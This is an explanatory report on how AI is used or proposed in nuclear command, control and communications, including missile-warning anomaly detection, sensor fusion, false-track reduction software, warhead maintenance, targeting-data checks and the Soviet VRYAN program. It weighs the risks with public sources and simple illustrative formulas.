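# AI in nuclear command, control and communications: anomaly detection, warhead maintenance and targeting-data checks

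## What nuclear command systems do and where AI already stands

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, computers and procedures through which a country's leaders learn of a possible attack, confer about it and give orders to nuclear forces. The American system has grown piece by piece since the radar lines of the 1950s. Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components in it today in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Militaries and weapons laboratories propose using artificial intelligence (AI) for three supporting jobs: spotting anomalies in warning data and networks, predicting when warheads and their equipment need maintenance, and checking targeting data for errors. None of these jobs includes deciding whether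 to launch, though the results of anomaly detection may go straight to the people who make that decision.

Governments classify much of the detail about AI in nuclear command systems. Public discussion also tends not to distinguish between systems that are fielded (in service), in development (funded or under contract) or only proposed, so it helps to ask which of these describes any given system.

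American officials also separate NC3 from nuclear command and control (NC2). NC2 is the President's exercise of authority over nuclear forces through an established chain of command. NC3 adds the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people that carry that authority. The distinction matters for AI because a promise that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons concerns NC2. Software that sorts radar returns belongs to NC3, and it can change the information the President receives without breaking that promise.

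Both have to meet what planners call the "always/never" requirement. A presidential order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off without one. Software that helps with one half of the requirement can hurt the other, so a claim that an AI function makes nuclear command "more reliable" is incomplete unless it specifies which half.

### One warning, from sensor to forces

Infrared satellites detect a missile by the heat of its engine during the first minutes of flight. The six American satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS, fielded) detect a launch within minutes of lift-off. Ground radars then track the missile through the middle part of its flight, adding to the satellite data. Cortino and Murphy list radar sites in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom.

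Operators then have to judge what the sensors have detected, and responsibility for this work is divided. US Space Command is responsible for the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses their data. US Strategic Command, which plans and directs nuclear operations, is responsible for the integrity of the warning system as a whole. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, written questions and answers from 2025, before Correll took over Strategic Command, describes this division. The joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) performs the warning mission for the continent. A learned model used to fuse the data would therefore run on one command's equipment while another command was responsible for the integrity of the whole system, and someone would have to decide in advance who is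 responsible for the model's mistakes.

The main safeguard at this step is dual phenomenology, the requirement that two sensor types working on different physical principles report the same attack. Infrared satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so something that causes a false alarm in one, such as sunlight glinting off high cloud, will usually not affect the other. As an illustration, each sensor type might wrongly indicate a mass attack in one hour out of 10,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in the same hour only once in 100 million hours (10,000 × 10,000), or roughly once in 11,000 years.

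That figure holds only if the two feeds fail independently. If both pass through the same software, a single bug can produce both false reports, and the figure becomes the rate at which that bug occurs. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. It is the main reason for caution about AI that merges sensor data before an operator sees it. Such a model combines readings from sensors that work on two different physical principles into one assessment, so the operator may no longer be able to tell that the radar detected nothing.

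The safeguard also doesn't always work in practice as it is defined. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) writes that SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the President. He also notes that the United States has closed its southern-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves it more exposed to missiles on southern paths. Radar confirmation of such a missile would presumably come late or not at all. Newer constellations of many cheaper satellites lack the formal nuclear certification that SBIRS has, so officials have yet to work out how much weight to give their data relative to data from SBIRS. AI-assisted fusion is one proposed way to combine the data, but it would also need certification.

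If the warning survives assessment, officers convene a series of scripted conferences over secure lines, linking the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Participants assess the warning data in the early conferences, move to a missile attack conference if the signs of a launch grow stronger, and use the last conference to oversee the sending of orders. This staging has proved useful at least once, in 1979, when an error with a training tape at NORAD led to a threat assessment conference that, Hays notes, never escalated to a missile attack conference.

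Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase called the "football", which holds war plans and communications equipment. The President proves his identity with codes from a card, and can choose a prepared option or ask for a plan adapted to the crisis. The command centre then turns the decision into a short encrypted order, called an Emergency Action Message, and sends it simultaneously by radio, by satellite and from aircraft that transmit very-low-frequency signals, which penetrate seawater and reach submerged submarines.

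At the receiving end, crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act independently at each critical step, and most American weapons also have electronic locks that open only to an authorised code. Hays points out that the designers of these locks meant them to slow things down. Many other delays in the chain are also deliberate, including ones that engineers may want to remove.

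### The time budget

According to Hays, an intercontinental attack could leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, depending on the missile's origin and path, while regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons could leave only minutes. The 30-minute figure has hardly changed since 1957, when the Soviet Union developed a missile that could reach the continental United States in under half an hour.

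The leaders do not get all of that time. Their share is what the other steps leave over:

D = W − A − C − X

Here W is the warning time, A the time operators take to assess the data, C the time it takes to convene the conference and brief the President, and X the time it takes to send and carry out an order before the first warheads land. D is the time left for the decision. As an illustration, if A is 3 minutes, C is 5 and X is 6, they total 14 minutes. D is then 16 minutes with 30 minutes of warning, but only one minute with 15.

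If an AI tool cut assessment from three minutes to one, leaders with 30 minutes of warning would have 18 minutes to think instead of 16, while leaders with 15 minutes of warning would have three instead of one. Machine speed is therefore most attractive when warning is shortest, but that is also when nobody has time to catch the software's mistakes. If the tool raised a query that took operators two extra minutes to resolve, leaders with 15 minutes of warning would have no time left to think.

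This deadline applies only to a leader who wants to launch before the missiles arrive. Hays sets out three broad options: respond once a large attack is unambiguously confirmed, wait until the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack and then choose. The United States deliberately does not publish which it favours. A leader who is willing to wait has more time, so the case for using AI to speed up warning assessment is weaker and applies largely to people who already want the option of launching early.

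Hays is fairly hopeful that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, leaving time for longer conferences among more people. He adds that other experts fear decision aids at this stage would raise the risk of miscalculation. The arithmetic doesn't settle the disagreement, because an organisation that gains two minutes could use them to deliberate or could adopt a faster script.

### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

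Whether nuclear command "already uses AI" depends heavily on what counts as AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), another IST primer, uses the term broadly enough to include decades-old software.

The oldest kind is fixed-rule automation, in which engineers write down the conditions and the computer applies them. For example, a rule might alert the operator if a heat source exceeds a set brightness and moves faster than a set speed for ten seconds. Mishra and Reiner describe missile early warning as rule-based software that identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation. A reviewer can read such a rule line by line and, if it fails, can usually find the condition that was wrong.

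Machine learning replaces the written rule with one that the computer derives from examples. Engineers supply past data, often with labels such as "launch" and "not a launch", and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the data. Deep learning does this with neural networks of many layers and is especially good at finding patterns that people struggle to describe, such as those in images or radio signals. People can't simply read the resulting rule, so reviewers have to judge it largely by its performance on test cases. That judgment is reliable only to the extent that the test cases resemble the conditions in which the model will be used, and there are no real examples of a mass nuclear attack to test it on.

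A large language model is also a learned model, trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. It can summarise intelligence reports or answer questions in ordinary prose. This range makes it useful but hard to test, because the possible inputs are practically unlimited and false answers read as smoothly as true ones. Mishra and Reiner report that many of the systems in use rely instead on conventional statistics, supervised learning and rules.

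Their classification is inconsistent about expert systems, which are programs that apply a stored body of specialist knowledge. They first list these among "deterministic" systems, meaning those in which the same input always gives the same output, but later describe them as using machine learning and improving with experience. A classic expert system does not learn; a person has to change its rules. Determinism is also a poor dividing line because a trained neural network can give the same output for the same input every time. It is more useful to ask whether a reviewer can inspect a system's rules or can only test its behavior.

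### Three supporting jobs

Anomaly detection software compares data with a learned or supplied model of what is normal and flags whatever departs from it. In warning data, a departure might come from a failing sensor, an unusual natural event or a launch. In a communications network, it might come from an intruder or a broken router. A person then has to work out the cause.

Predictive maintenance means servicing a part when data suggest it will soon fail, instead of on a fixed schedule or after it breaks. Such maintenance falls under NC3 when it covers radios, ground terminals and command aircraft, and Mishra and Reiner list predicting equipment failures as an established use of machine learning in NC3.

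Warhead maintenance belongs to the wider nuclear weapons enterprise rather than to NC3, and falls under the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy. Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the agency's Administrator is responsible for all programmes that maintain the safety, reliability and performance of the stockpile, and stays outside the Defense Department's operational control. Warhead maintenance is easily mistaken for part of NC3 because the Pentagon's list of NC3 functions includes "force management", which covers maintenance support for nuclear forces. A model that predicts how a warhead component will age works over months and years, and has different data and a different owner from a model used in NC3. If it errs, engineers may have time to open another warhead and check. Its success is not evidence that a similar model would be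 safe in a warning centre.

The third job is checking targeting data. Each target has a database record that gives its identity, location, function, date of last review and source. A checking program compares these records with one another and with newer information, and flags those that look wrong or out of date. This is much narrower than "adaptive targeting", in which AI would help re-rank targets as a crisis unfolds. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), Sylvia Mishra, who works on nuclear policy there, lists adaptive targeting, strategic warning and decision support, but not maintenance, as the three areas likely to see the most AI and create the highest risk.

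### American adoption in 2025 and 2026

In the same Institute for Security and Technology (IST) interview, Mishra said without qualification in July 2025 that AI is already used in sensors for threat detection and in early-warning components that feed NC3, and that it is being integrated broadly across the enterprise. Her claim deserves some weight because IST had recently held a workshop that included people who had worked directly with American nuclear systems. But she named no system and gave no source. If AI is defined to include rule-based software, her statement could be true even if little had changed in the warning centres for twenty years.

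The closest thing to a named example is Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for NORAD. Mishra and Reiner treat it as in service, based on a 2021 press report, and write that it lets operators assess threats faster. Other programmes are further from service.

| System | Job | Status | AI content in public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
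| SBIRS | Detects launches by their heat | Fielded | Rule-based, if it fits Mishra and Reiner's general description of early warning |
| Pathfinder | Merges sensor data for NORAD | Fielded, according to Mishra and Reiner | Machine learning |
| Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | Replaces SBIRS | In development | Cortino and Murphy mention none |
| Evolved Strategic SATCOM | Replaces the satellites that carry protected nuclear communications | In development | Room for AI later, including automated anomaly detection, according to Hays |
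| AI-driven fusion across US and allied radars | Shares out tracking between sensors | Proposed | Central to the idea, as Hays describes it |

Strategic Command's statements support AI but give few specifics. General Anthony Cotton, its commander until December 2025, told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for all actions critical to a presidential decision. Mishra and Reiner, who quote the passage, see it as a sign of momentum and contrast it with the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI directly. But in the same passage Cotton said the command still needed data scientists and spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which implies that adoption was not complete.

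Correll, who succeeded him, did not mention AI in eleven consecutive written answers on NC3 that he gave the Senate Armed Services Committee before his confirmation. The answers covered who is in charge, how the command works with the armed services, and cybersecurity, where he reported "tremendous strides" over two years. He also promised to explore "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for keeping the network available.

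Under Correll, the command has also been setting up an NC3 Innovation Alliance, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. This research agreement is open to companies, universities and other non-federal bodies with "innovative technologies" for nuclear command. AI firms could well join, but the agreement covers research, not purchases. Correll had told the senators that the centre now running the alliance should not have the power to acquire systems. The armed services buy them, so anything the alliance produces will start as a proposal.

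In August 2026, Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported that Correll spoke of modernising nuclear command and of integrating AI and autonomous systems. He listed the two side by side, which is not the same as saying that AI is going into nuclear command, although a headline could easily give that impression.

In June 2026, War on the Rocks asked the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp to revisit their 2024 argument about AI and nuclear stability. They said nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the conflict with Iran. They added that nuclear work has not stopped, and gave cybersecurity for NC3 as an example.

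This can fit with Mishra's account, because she was describing what is present somewhere in the system and they were describing what the Pentagon is pushing. Both can be right if American nuclear command has a lot of old automation, some machine learning in the sensors and data tools that feed it, continuing work on network defence, and no visible rush to put newer models in the warning centres. That seems the most likely picture from the public evidence, though classified work could change it.

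AI can also affect nuclear command indirectly, through the intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear warning. An analyst who uses a language model to summarise reports about an adversary's missile forces may shape what participants in a threat conference hear, even if no one has installed AI in NC3. If the Pentagon keeps concentrating its AI effort on intelligence, this indirect influence may matter sooner than any of the programmes still in development.

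### China, Russia, Britain and France

The other nuclear powers' policy positions are easier to find than descriptions of their systems. Mishra told the Institute for Security and Technology that little is understood about exactly how adversaries are integrating AI, and that the United States, China and Russia have not agreed on standards for testing the robustness of algorithms in critical systems. She expects more nuclear-armed states to integrate AI as they come to see a military advantage in it.

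China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp described the agreement to War on the Rocks as a valuable first step. The commitment concerns NC2 and leaves China free to use any software in its satellites, radars and command networks.

Russia inherited Perimeter, probably the best-known piece of automation in nuclear history. The Soviet Union fielded it in the 1980s to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership, with a small duty crew as the last human step. Perimeter was built on fixed rules, so outsiders can learn from it about Soviet fears of a surprise attack but very little about Russian machine learning today. More recently, Russia proposed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and legal limits on them, for a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons in general,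 to which China and the United States also contributed.

In Britain's most famous arrangement, the Prime Minister issues "letters of last resort" to the captains of the Trident submarines, with instructions in case all communications fail. Hays finds no public evidence of an American equivalent. Britain also hosts one of the American warning radars, so if Washington put learned software into that network, it would reach British soil whatever London's own policy. France and Germany have published eleven principles on lethal autonomous weapons, which Cortino and Murphy consider a promising starting point for binding rules on human control. The principles do not show what software runs inside French command posts, and China's 2024 agreement with Washington does not show whether Chinese warning radars already use learned classifiers.

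## Detecting anomalies in missile-warning data

Infrared satellites detect a lot of heat from sources other than missiles. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real one, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article from Space Systems Command, the service's acquisition arm. That works out to five or six real events a month.

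In missile warning, "anomaly detection" can mean three jobs: telling a missile from something else, telling a sensor fault from a real signal, and inferring that an attack is coming before anything is launched. The first two can be studied from real events, because missiles fly several times a month somewhere in the world and sensors fail often enough for engineers to study the failures. For the third, nobody has ever recorded the run-up to a nuclear missile attack.

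### From heat source to alert

Engineers can build such software with fixed rules, a supervised classifier or an unsupervised detector. A supervised classifier is a model trained on examples that people have labelled "missile" or "not a missile". An unsupervised detector learns what is usual from a mass of unlabelled, ordinary data, then scores each new reading by how far it departs from that. A real system would probably combine all three, using each for the steps it suits.

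When the software collects data, it has to record which sensor produced each reading and when. A fixed rule at this stage might drop anything below a set brightness. Such a rule is simple to run and check, but later steps can't recover the readings it drops. Colonel Stevie Medeiros of Space Systems Command makes a similar point in Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, saying that data the command sorted through in the past may contain traces that are useful for other missions. Learned methods need a large archive of data, and a supervised classifier also needs that archive to be correctly labelled. An unsupervised detector can use the archive without labels, but it will learn to treat any undiagnosed sensor faults in the data as normal.

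Next, the software needs a picture of normal conditions for each place, season and time of day. The simplest version measures how far a reading lies from the local average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the reading, μ is the average for that place and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much readings there usually vary. Suppose a reading of 160 comes from a quiet stretch of ocean where μ is 100 and σ is 10. Then z is 6, far outside the usual range. Over an oilfield with burning gas flares, where σ might be 40, the same reading gives a z of only 1.5. A fixed rule can do much the same with a table of limits for each region, as long as someone keeps the table up to date. An unsupervised detector can update itself, which is convenient but risky, because after months of war daily missile fire would count as normal. A supervised classifier learns what is normal from the "not a missile"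 examples, so its baseline is only as current as its last training.

The software then reduces each event to features, measurements that help tell events apart, such as heat signature (how the engine's brightness changes as it burns), speed, altitude and shape. In a fixed-rule system, engineers choose both the features and the limits. A supervised classifier can use features that people chose or, if it is a deep network, find its own in the raw images. Features chosen by people are probably better for a warning centre, since an operator can understand "too slow for a missile" but not a network's internal numbers. The choice of features matters most for an unsupervised detector, because it has no labels to show which ones are relevant and will mostly find unusual clouds if engineers give it twenty measurements of cloud cover.

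The methods differ most in how they score and classify events. A rule returns yes or no, and a supervised classifier returns a number between 0 and 1. That number should be read as a probability only if events that score 0.9 turn out to be missiles about nine times in ten, though people tend to read it as one. An unsupervised detector returns an event's distance from normal, which doesn't show what caused it. The events and scores below are illustrative.

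| Event | Fixed rule: hot, climbing and faster than 1 km per second | Supervised classifier | Unsupervised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a familiar missile from a familiar site | Alert | 0.98 | Slightly unusual |
| Explosion at a fuel depot | No alert | 0.05 | Very unusual |
| New missile with a slower, dimmer launch | No alert if it misses any one condition | 0.40 | Very unusual |
| A hundred familiar missiles at once | A hundred alerts | 0.98 for each | Far outside anything on record |

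Engineers have many examples of what a single missile looks like, from tests, space launches and wars, but none of a mass nuclear attack. This lack of attack data, the standard objection to machine learning in nuclear warning, makes a supervised classifier a poor tool for deciding whether a hundred missiles are an attack, but it is still a reasonable tool for deciding whether one track is a missile. Fixed rules are better suited to judging an attack, because they can count the missiles and use the physics of flight to calculate likely impact points without data from a past attack. An unsupervised detector is a useful backstop for missiles that nobody has seen before, provided that people have time to investigate what it flags.

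*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites experts who expected AI in nuclear systems to be rule-based because the consequences of failure would be so severe. But Hruby and Miller also point out that rules fail in situations nobody wrote a rule for, and that learned models fail in situations outside their training. Simulation can fill some of the gaps. For example, engineers can model the combustion of a rocket that has rarely flown and add the results to real launch data. Hruby and Miller are more cautious about simulating failures of the warning system itself, because there are few real cases to check the simulations against.

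Combining sensor data is probably the step where a learned model could do the most harm. A fixed rule can require a satellite and a radar to report the same object while keeping the two reports separate. A supervised model would learn from past launches how much weight to give each sensor, but many of those launches take place at test ranges and on battlefields that American warning radars can't see. The model could learn that real missiles often come without a radar report, and so discount a missing report during an apparent attack on the United States, when it should count as evidence of a false alarm. An unsupervised detector has a more modest use. It can flag unusual disagreements between sensors and leave both reports in front of the operator.

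Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, another primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, expect AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. They present this as an assumption drawn from official documents and give no test results.

Finally, the system raises an alert if the score passes a threshold, which sets the balance between false alarms and misses. Countries differ in who receives the alert first. In the United States, NORAD analysts check a satellite detection against radar before passing it on. In Russia, according to Hruby and Miller, the system automatically warns the leadership, while a duty operator can use a separate channel to argue for blocking the warning as a suspected error. The same classifier would be more dangerous in the Russian arrangement because its mistakes could reach leaders before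 anyone had checked them.

The American arrangement could change too. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress in 2020 that people should supervise missile detection instead of approving each result, to take advantage of the machines' speed. But *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a profile from the US military's media service, DVIDS, credits a junior Space Force operator with beating an automated task every time and making missile reports faster and more accurate. The profile is promotional and doesn't describe the task or the number of trials, so it is weak evidence that automation isn't always faster.

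### Sorting missiles from false tracks

The clearest public example of a supervised classifier for this work is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman has been building for the SBIRS satellites. A team at Space Systems Command proposed it in an internal competition and won $3 million towards a budget of $5.4 million. The software measures dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, and compares them with archived tracks that operators have identified. In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the team found the software could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. In a month with 6,500 events, about 1,300 would remain.

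The claim that no real event was lost may be based on only about 83 real events. Sodders does not give the split between real and false tracks, but the ratio that operators see would imply that number. Keeping all 83 is a good result, but much less reassuring than keeping all of 100,000, and the sample may have included few unfamiliar missiles or none.

Accounts also conflict on what the software does with a doubtful track. Space Systems Command wrote of reducing the false events "presented to operators". John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, in January 2024 that the software would still show such a track to the operator, who would decide. The difference matters greatly for safety because operators could not catch a real missile track that the software wrongly hid. If the software only labels doubtful tracks, operators still have 6,500 events to get through,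 although they could start with those most likely to be real.

The Space Force planned to accept the software for operational use by March 2025, but there seems to be no public notice that it did. Northrop Grumman's undated web page *Ground Systems* calls the software a "concept" and gives the reduction as 70%. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* applies the 80% figure to SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, so the two numbers may refer to different sets of data. Given the public evidence, the software is best treated as in development.

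Its training data are also starting to become outdated. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, the 1970s predecessor of SBIRS, and is preparing to field a new warning network. A classifier trained on SBIRS archives would then face distribution shift, meaning that the data it processes in use would differ from its training data. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and that engineers have to add each country's new weapons to the training. The 80% figure would not necessarily hold for the new satellites.

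Radars must distinguish a warhead from the spent boosters, debris and sometimes decoys that coast through space with it after the missile's engine burns out. The Missile Defense Agency's *Advanced Object Classification (AOC) 1.1* (2025), a notice to possible suppliers, describes software for sorting these objects on the Upgraded Early Warning Radars. The software contains 37 algorithms, uses machine learning and needs no change to the radar hardware. The agency refers to the "development and fielding" of version 1.0. Version 1.1 is only proposed. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* described the notice as market research, and no contract seems to have followed.

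AOC 1.0 is a second named example, besides Pathfinder, of what appears to be fielded machine learning in equipment that supplies data for nuclear warning. It only helps missile defences distinguish threatening objects from harmless ones, and does not decide whether an attack is under way.

The agency wants version 1.1 to have a database of object types that can be reconfigured without recompiling the software or going back to the developer for updates or "assessments". The radars could then adapt quickly to a new missile, but an untested entry could also change how a warning radar classifies objects. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to check every change.

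### Comparing heat signatures with known launches

Hruby and Miller suggest another check (proposed): comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with the signatures of earlier launches from the same location. Engineers would keep a library of brightness curves, line up the new curve with each stored one and measure the gap between them, for example by adding up the squared differences:

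E = Σ (observed − stored)²

A small E means the new event resembles a known launch. This method can work with few examples, since the software can compare an event with even a single good recording of a missile. A reviewer can also compare the two curves by eye, which is easier than inspecting the inner workings of a neural network.

A poor match is harder to interpret, because it could come from a fire, a faulty sensor or a missile that nobody has recorded. Countries fly many of their missiles from test ranges, so the library would have the fewest records of launches from the operational silos, submarines and mobile launchers that an attacker would use. Operators could therefore use a good match to support a warning, but they shouldn't dismiss a warning because the match is poor.

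Even a perfect signature match shows only that someone has launched a missile, because a routine test and the first strike of a war can have the same heat signature. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) supports signature comparison but notes that judging whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that AI systems may lack.

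### Telling a faulty sensor from a real signal

Agahi and Hruby and Miller also propose using AI to look for patterns in sensor readings that point to equipment failure. The case for unsupervised detectors is strongest here, because sensors produce huge amounts of ordinary data and a fault often shows up as a departure from it. Supervised classifiers are also practical, because engineers can deliberately break a spare sensor and record what happens, whereas they can't stage a nuclear attack to collect data. Fixed rules cover simple failures, such as a temperature outside its limits or a data feed that has stopped.

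A damaged detector element may produce a bright spot that stays at the same point on the sensor even when the satellite shifts its aim, whereas a real heat source would move across the image. A second satellite watching the same region would detect a real launch but not the spot caused by the damaged element.

A real attack might look like a fault. Hundreds of bright tracks appearing within a minute would be far outside the normal range of peacetime data, and a detector whose only examples of such extremes came from broken equipment could label them a malfunction. If the software then suppressed the data, it would cause the warning system to miss the attack. A fault detector should therefore attach a note to a suspect warning and leave the warning in place until a person or a separate sensor has established whether it is real.

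A warning can be false even when the sensors are working properly. In the 1979 training-tape incident at NORAD, a check on the satellites would have found no fault. To catch that kind of error, the system has to track the provenance of each piece of data, or where it came from.

### Merging the data: FORGE and the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

The Space Force is already moving its satellite warning data onto one ground system, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), which is partly fielded. Space Operations Command reports that in September 2025 a warning squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data processing for operational use. Officials told Sodders that the system would support the round-the-clock national warning mission by early 2027. They also plan to add ground radars to the system so that operators can match satellite detections with radar data.

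There was no mention of machine learning in FORGE. With or without it, central processing exposes the satellite and radar reports to common-mode failure, in which a single fault affects both, so operators need to be able to see each original report.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has a more ambitious plan. In a solicitation titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with responses due on 24 September 2026, DIU asks companies for AI software that turns scattered sensor data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The system is still a proposal, and DIU has not announced a winner. DIU does not mention nuclear command or launch decisions, so it would be wrong to call this an NC3 launch system. But the same kinds of data are used for nuclear warning, and the requirements are unusually specific.

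The software would have to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. DIU wants it to detect and classify events, attribute them to particular actors or platforms, and distinguish objects that are close together even when the data are poor. It would also keep updating its models of how weapons perform.

DIU requires data to be displayed within five seconds of arrival, with a goal of two. The three-second difference hardly matters to a President with 15 minutes of warning, but it could matter to a missile-defence system choosing an interceptor, which suggests that DIU has that sort of use in mind.

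The software must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal conditions and bursts of about 5 gigabytes, roughly 170 to 250 times as much. A large attack would presumably produce such a burst. Yet DIU lists proven performance under two seconds at peak load as an advantage in a bid, not a requirement. Evaluators should ask for the finished product's delay at peak load, because an average over quiet days would hide any slowdown during bursts.

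Alerts would carry a confidence score, and DIU also asks for transparent reasoning and data provenance. These are sensible requirements, but a confidence score is hard to verify for events that have rarely occurred. DIU also asks for documentation that would let the government evaluate the algorithms, models and training data. It asks for open standards, which allow systems to work together but don't require a company to publish its code. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, incorrectly writes that DIU wants an open-source system.

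The results would go to operators as visual displays and directly to other machines as data to "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". DIU wants alerts that can support an analyst who makes the decision, a person who supervises, or a fully automated process. The same alert could therefore inform a person's decision in one installation and trigger an automated action in another, and a safety review of the software alone would not show how the alert is used.

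Companies would demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, where the data may differ from what the software would process in service. A successful prototype could then lead to a production contract without further competition, so the prototype stage may be the best chance to test the software on realistic data.

### Inferring an attack before launch

DIU also wants the software to uncover "predictive threat behaviors". Predicting a launch is much harder than recognising a missile in flight, because the signs are ambiguous. A mobile launcher leaving its base could be part of an exercise, a precaution or an attack.

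Hruby and Miller describe how AI might search satellite images for mobile missiles and signs of launch preparation, and cite a news report that the United States was developing such a system. Earlier notice would give leaders more time. But countries that rely on mobile missiles, such as China and North Korea, might fear losing them in a first strike and adopt a policy of launching on warning or striking first. John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has called the widespread use of AI to track other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising.

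Predictions could also weaken the checks that come after a launch is detected. Hruby and Miller suggest that if a satellite detects a launch from a site where analysts had already seen preparations, the system could send a warning before other sensors confirm it. This would save valuable time if the analysts' judgement was right. But if both the judgement and the detection were wrong, the system would have accepted a false detection on less evidence than usual, and leaders would be acting on it before radar could check it.

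The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical commentary from 2026, discusses prediction as part of "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before they fly. Its main commercial example is Ambient, a product from the company Rhombus that appears to be fielded outside NC3. Ambient made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. That figure is weak evidence of how it would perform in nuclear warning, since it mixes all kinds of predictions and doesn't separate false alarms from misses. Rhombus also says that it helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was not a nuclear escalation, although it might have looked like one. If the company's account is accurate, the same technology can prevent a false inference as well as create one.

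### VRYAN: computing the risk of attack

The Soviet Union tried to calculate the risk of a nuclear attack with a computer program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979 and describes its inputs as military, political and economic indicators. According to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a special KGB unit managed the program. VRYAN was meant to objectively measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power, and to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be considered.

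Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, which quotes the PFIAB report, says that the program's database had more than 40,000 weighted elements and that more than 200 KGB employees entered new data. The weights were based on the premise that Soviet decline might tempt the United States to strike first.

A much simplified model with invented weights illustrates what that premise does:

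R = 0.7 × (100 − S) + 0.3 × P

R is the computed risk of an American attack, S is Soviet strength relative to the United States, and P is the level of reported American preparations. S and P range from 0 to 100. If S is 60 and P is 20, R is 34. If S then falls to 45 because the Soviet economy has had some bad years, R rises by almost a third, to 44.5, although the United States has done nothing.

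Soviet leaders believed that the balance was moving against them. A CIA study (1997) found that the KGB in the early 1980s believed the world situation was turning against the Soviet Union and making it more vulnerable. Under VRYAN's premise, that pessimism counted as evidence of an American threat.

The KGB's collection methods could push the result in the same direction. According to PFIAB, the KGB and some allied services gave top priority to gathering signs that the United States or NATO was preparing a sudden attack. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a joint effort with East German foreign intelligence that ran from 1981 to 1989, and a KGB catalogue from 1984 or 1985 with 292 indicators that might precede an attack. Officers who have to look for these signs will presumably find more of them. In the simplified model, if the extra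 searching alone raises P from 20 to 40, R rises again, from 44.5 to 50.5.

It is hard to know how much VRYAN influenced Soviet decisions. PFIAB concluded that the Soviets were "highly dependent on a computer model" during the war scare of the early 1980s, but leaders who already feared decline may have trusted the program because its output matched their views. The CIA study concluded that the Soviet alert probably reflected genuine fear more than propaganda. Historians still disagree about how close the scare of November 1983 came to war.

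VRYAN also shows the limits of the usual argument for inspectable systems. The KGB's specialists could presumably read every weight in the model, but a reviewer who shared its premise would have seen nothing to correct. Events could not easily prove the model wrong either, because a year without an American attack might mean that Washington had never planned one or that Soviet vigilance had deterred it.

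## Setting the alarm threshold when real attacks are almost never seen

No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so nobody can tune a warning system by comparing its alerts with past attacks. Engineers still have to choose an alarm threshold, and lowering it produces more false alarms while raising it produces more missed attacks.

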